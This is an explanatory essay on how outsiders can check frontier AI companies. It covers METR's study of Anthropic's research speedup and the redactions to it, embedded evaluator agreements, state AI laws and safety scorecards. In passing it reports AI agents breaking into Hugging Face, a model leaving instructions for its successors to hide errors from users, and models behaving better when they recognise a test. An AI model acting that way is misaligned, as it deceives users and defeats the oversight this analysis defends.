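thezvi makes this criticism of Amodei directly. As he sees it, Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and draws its rivals into both races. That might be a fair trade if the top were high enough, but he thinks Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei anticipated much of this in an earlier essay. He thinks the danger depends heavily on who builds AI and how, so a careful developer can reduce it across the whole industry. He also says that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a footnote, he accepts that a developer that trails its competitors can still set an example for them, though less effectively.

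OpenAI had the stronger model when Anthropic published its framework, yet OpenAI published its own within three months. If a company near the front has almost as much influence as the leader, a leader can use most of its lead for extra testing and lose little influence. Anthropic's need to compete may justify staying close to its rivals, but it is a poor reason to be ahead of them.

Neither man can measure whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk. This is uncomfortable because Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A company that lowered that chance by one percentage point would do more good than almost any other organisation, but it would do as much harm if it raised the chance by a point while trying to help.

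### Telling a reason from an excuse

Outsiders can't read a chief executive's mind, but they can compare what a company promised with what it did when the promise became expensive.

A company should write down what it will not do to keep up with competitors before anyone offers it money to do those things. Anthropic did this for the two military uses and kept those limits after the president ordered agencies to drop the company. Its 2023 pledge to pause training was also such a limit, but Anthropic abandoned it, partly because of competition. The company seems more willing to give up revenue than its place at the frontier, since it risked losing some customers by keeping the military limits but could have lost that place by keeping the pledge.

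Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", but his essay gives no total. thezvi thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A company could settle such arguments by publishing an estimate of the revenue it expects to lose when it makes each decision. Anthropic's six-week training delay, for example, would cost about $1.5bn if the resulting model arrived six weeks late and added 20% to revenue of $65bn a year. It would cost nothing if the model would not have been ready any sooner without the delay.

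*Under what condition would the company leave the race?* Amodei has promised to stop if he decides that nobody can build AI safely, but he doesn't say what finding would convince him. A usable condition might be that the company stops frontier training if outside reviewers reject its safety case for two models in a row. It could also commit to stopping if no rival has adopted any of its five most expensive practices by the end of 2028, because the race to the top would then have failed by its own standard and would no longer be a reason to continue.

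A company also has to be able to afford to stop training frontier models. Anthropic has commitments of $895.4bn, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If it stopped training frontier models and kept selling the ones it has, it would gradually lose customers as rivals improved, but it would still have to meet those commitments. A company that wants to be able to stop should sign shorter contracts, even though short-term computing power currently costs Anthropic much more. It could also negotiate the right to rent out chips it no longer needs, on condition that whoever rents them doesn't use them to train a frontier model.

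## Letting outsiders check what the company does

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. It said it was less confident of this than before because its best tests no longer detected improvements well (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version, where its central estimate was just under a doubling and it said that the pace had plausibly more than doubled. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

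The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to two. Employees who write such documents know which answer would suit their employer, and they decide what to include. They also make honest mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's size, questions and framing.

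### How much each kind of check can see

The table runs from the check that shows outsiders least to the one that shows them most.

| Kind of check | What outsiders see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The company's claims and reasoning | Anything the company leaves out |
| Tests of finished models | How a model behaves when given questions and tasks | Earlier versions, and how employees use them |
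| Audits of procedures | Whether staff followed the written rules | Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, training records, incidents and staff | Whatever the agreement excludes, or they have no time to read |

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo does external testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the main model in that attack was indeed internal.

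In September, OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop a run when the standard allowed 30 minutes. An audit of procedures would have revealed this delay, but probably not the agents' message board in July, because OpenAI had no rule about message boards for an auditor to check.

Outsiders can sometimes examine a company's internal models without working there. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' written reasoning for a report on the risks of AI agents. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the report.

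### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

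The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so researchers can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A single benchmark, by contrast, stops measuring progress once every new model gets nearly everything right.

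Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months based on that interval.

The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. When METR made other choices in its analysis, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the speedup is smaller than it looks, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what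 counts as success.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this speedup by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI added the rest. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

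Employees estimated that AI helped much more. Those using Anthropic's strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A METR experiment with the tools of early 2025 gives good reason to discount this estimate. Experienced programmers in it thought AI had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. In a later survey by METR (2026), its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about such results.

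Even if the employees were right, their figure could be consistent with a doubling. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half their work and can't help with the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes 54% of the time it used to (0.5 + 0.5/12), so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times as it got more detailed information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within the METR team. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial speedup, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

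The result bears on Anthropic's rules. In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the framework and the November findings to mean that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A threshold takes effect only when Anthropic declares that a model has crossed it.

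### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down.

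Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who oversees the company's frontier safety framework. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on the same subject.

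The roadmap argument is good, because a public account of which methods doubled Anthropic's pace would help every rival do the same. But those details are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which listed on the stock market two weeks later. A reader can't tell whether a given cut protected the public or the company's lead. METR itself conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

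Readers can still check some of it. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can also plot the scores of Anthropic's public models, though this won't settle whether the pace has changed. thezvi notes that on those models alone, one could argue that it has not, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The speedup is clear only with the internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. If Anthropic sells those models, outsiders can test them and check METR's figures.

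Anthropic could do more without helping its rivals. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report now, as it did with unfixed software flaws, and release the text in a year or two, when the methods are out of date. It could also let a second group of experts read the full version and say whether they agree. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, which thezvi supports. That would give the evidence to people who can act on it, though Congress has a poor record of keeping secrets.

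### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The study began before Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators, and McCandlish said the two were separate. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to keep that promise. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

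METR's embedded team has better publication terms than METR had in its earlier work for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only one document. Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's findings and may remove only narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the text. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic reportedly became more open during the talks.

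OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators followed on 16 November. The terms differ a great deal between evaluators.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | No veto, narrow cuts |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
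| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models and records, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to cut confidential evidence |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and safety documents | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo studies a problem that OpenAI has already encountered. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

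Apollo's main protection is the right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right matters most for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, as Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees are unlikely to complain about managers on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist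 yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The lack of standards is a fair excuse for starting small, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI starts so far below the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September, when Anthropic had already given METR something close to it. thezvi notes that METR had proposed a broad survey that included internal incidents, but will instead examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to tell evaluators less.

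### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate or own shares in it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models. It also needs their permission to do most of its work, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that annoys it.

Other evaluators are less clearly independent. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money by helping clients use Claude. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5bn. Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

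UA.News reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. But the arrangement lacks many of the features of bank supervision. American bank examiners work for public agencies. A bank can't pick the individual examiners, turn them away or decide which records they read, and lying to them is a crime. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its managers, while METR can only publish.

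Large banks also pay fees that fund some of their supervisors. This can weaken oversight when a bank can switch regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which critics considered more lenient. AI companies could pay into a shared fund, and a single public body could choose the evaluators, so no company could take its fees to a more lenient evaluator.

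An outside check can be useful even when its findings are secret. Bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, but someone with power over the bank has read the evidence. When Anthropic cuts evidence from a METR report, it's possible that nobody with power over Anthropic has seen it. Even that power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

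The number of inspectors matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If 1% of a company's training runs break its safety rules, evaluators who examine 50 runs at random have a 60% chance of finding no violation (0.99^50). They would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small team can do better by choosing the riskiest runs, but it needs enough access to identify them.

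### What the law requires and the accord promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers that release a new frontier model to publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how involved outsiders were. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which is the most useful of these requirements for catching problems before release. The law also penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an audit, so officials may struggle to tell when a statement is false.

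New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The staff there may not know much about AI, but they have experience with how companies behave under inspection.

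Illinois's SB 315 goes further by introducing audits from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company follows its framework, which neither a published policy nor a fine can do. The auditors will need access to internal records, and the law will achieve much less if companies can choose a lenient auditor. Audits that start in 2028 will also come too late for the models companies are training now.

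The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers more of the industry but has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee safety. A company that falsely claimed to have had an audit might be liable for deceiving customers or, if its shares are publicly traded, investors, but one that quietly did nothing would probably face no penalty.

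The accord also lets companies decide how much they must do to comply. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is plausible even though the assessments fall well short of what Altman had promised 17 days earlier, which shows how little the accord requires.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Several outside groups have tried to grade companies. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had independent experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or just below. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent extremely capable AI from causing a catastrophe.

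In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on public evidence that the companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

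At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025, though not all on time. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

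All these scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting their weights may have good security but not disclose it, which is sometimes sensible. A company can also score well by publishing a careful policy that its staff ignore. OpenAI scored 83% about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no one could have predicted the break-in from its public documents.

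Averages also hide the failures that matter most. A company that fully kept seven of eight promises but left its weights unprotected would score 87.5% if all eight counted equally. For catastrophic risk, it makes more sense to look at a company's worst score. Grades also become outdated when companies change their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause two months after the Future of Life Institute gave it the top grade.

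### Documents to ask for

A journalist, investor or legislator who wants to check a frontier company can ask for the following.

1. The contract with each outside evaluator. It shows who pays, what the evaluator can see, who can cut the report and who can end the work early. If the company won't publish the terms, assume that it can veto the findings.
2. A list of every cut in an evaluator's report, with the reason and the date when it expires. Rivals' methods catch up quickly, so a cut that never expires needs a better reason than competition.
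3. A log of the evaluators' requests for records or interviews, including those the company refused or delayed. A rising number of refusals is an early sign that the arrangement is failing.
4. The benchmark scores and training dates of the company's strongest internal models, under code names if necessary. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether it has slowed down.
5. An incident log that gives the time of each alert, the time when staff stopped the model, and who made the decision.
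6. The evaluators' recommendations, with the company's answer to each and confirmation from the evaluators that the repair works. That confirmation was missing for the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring.
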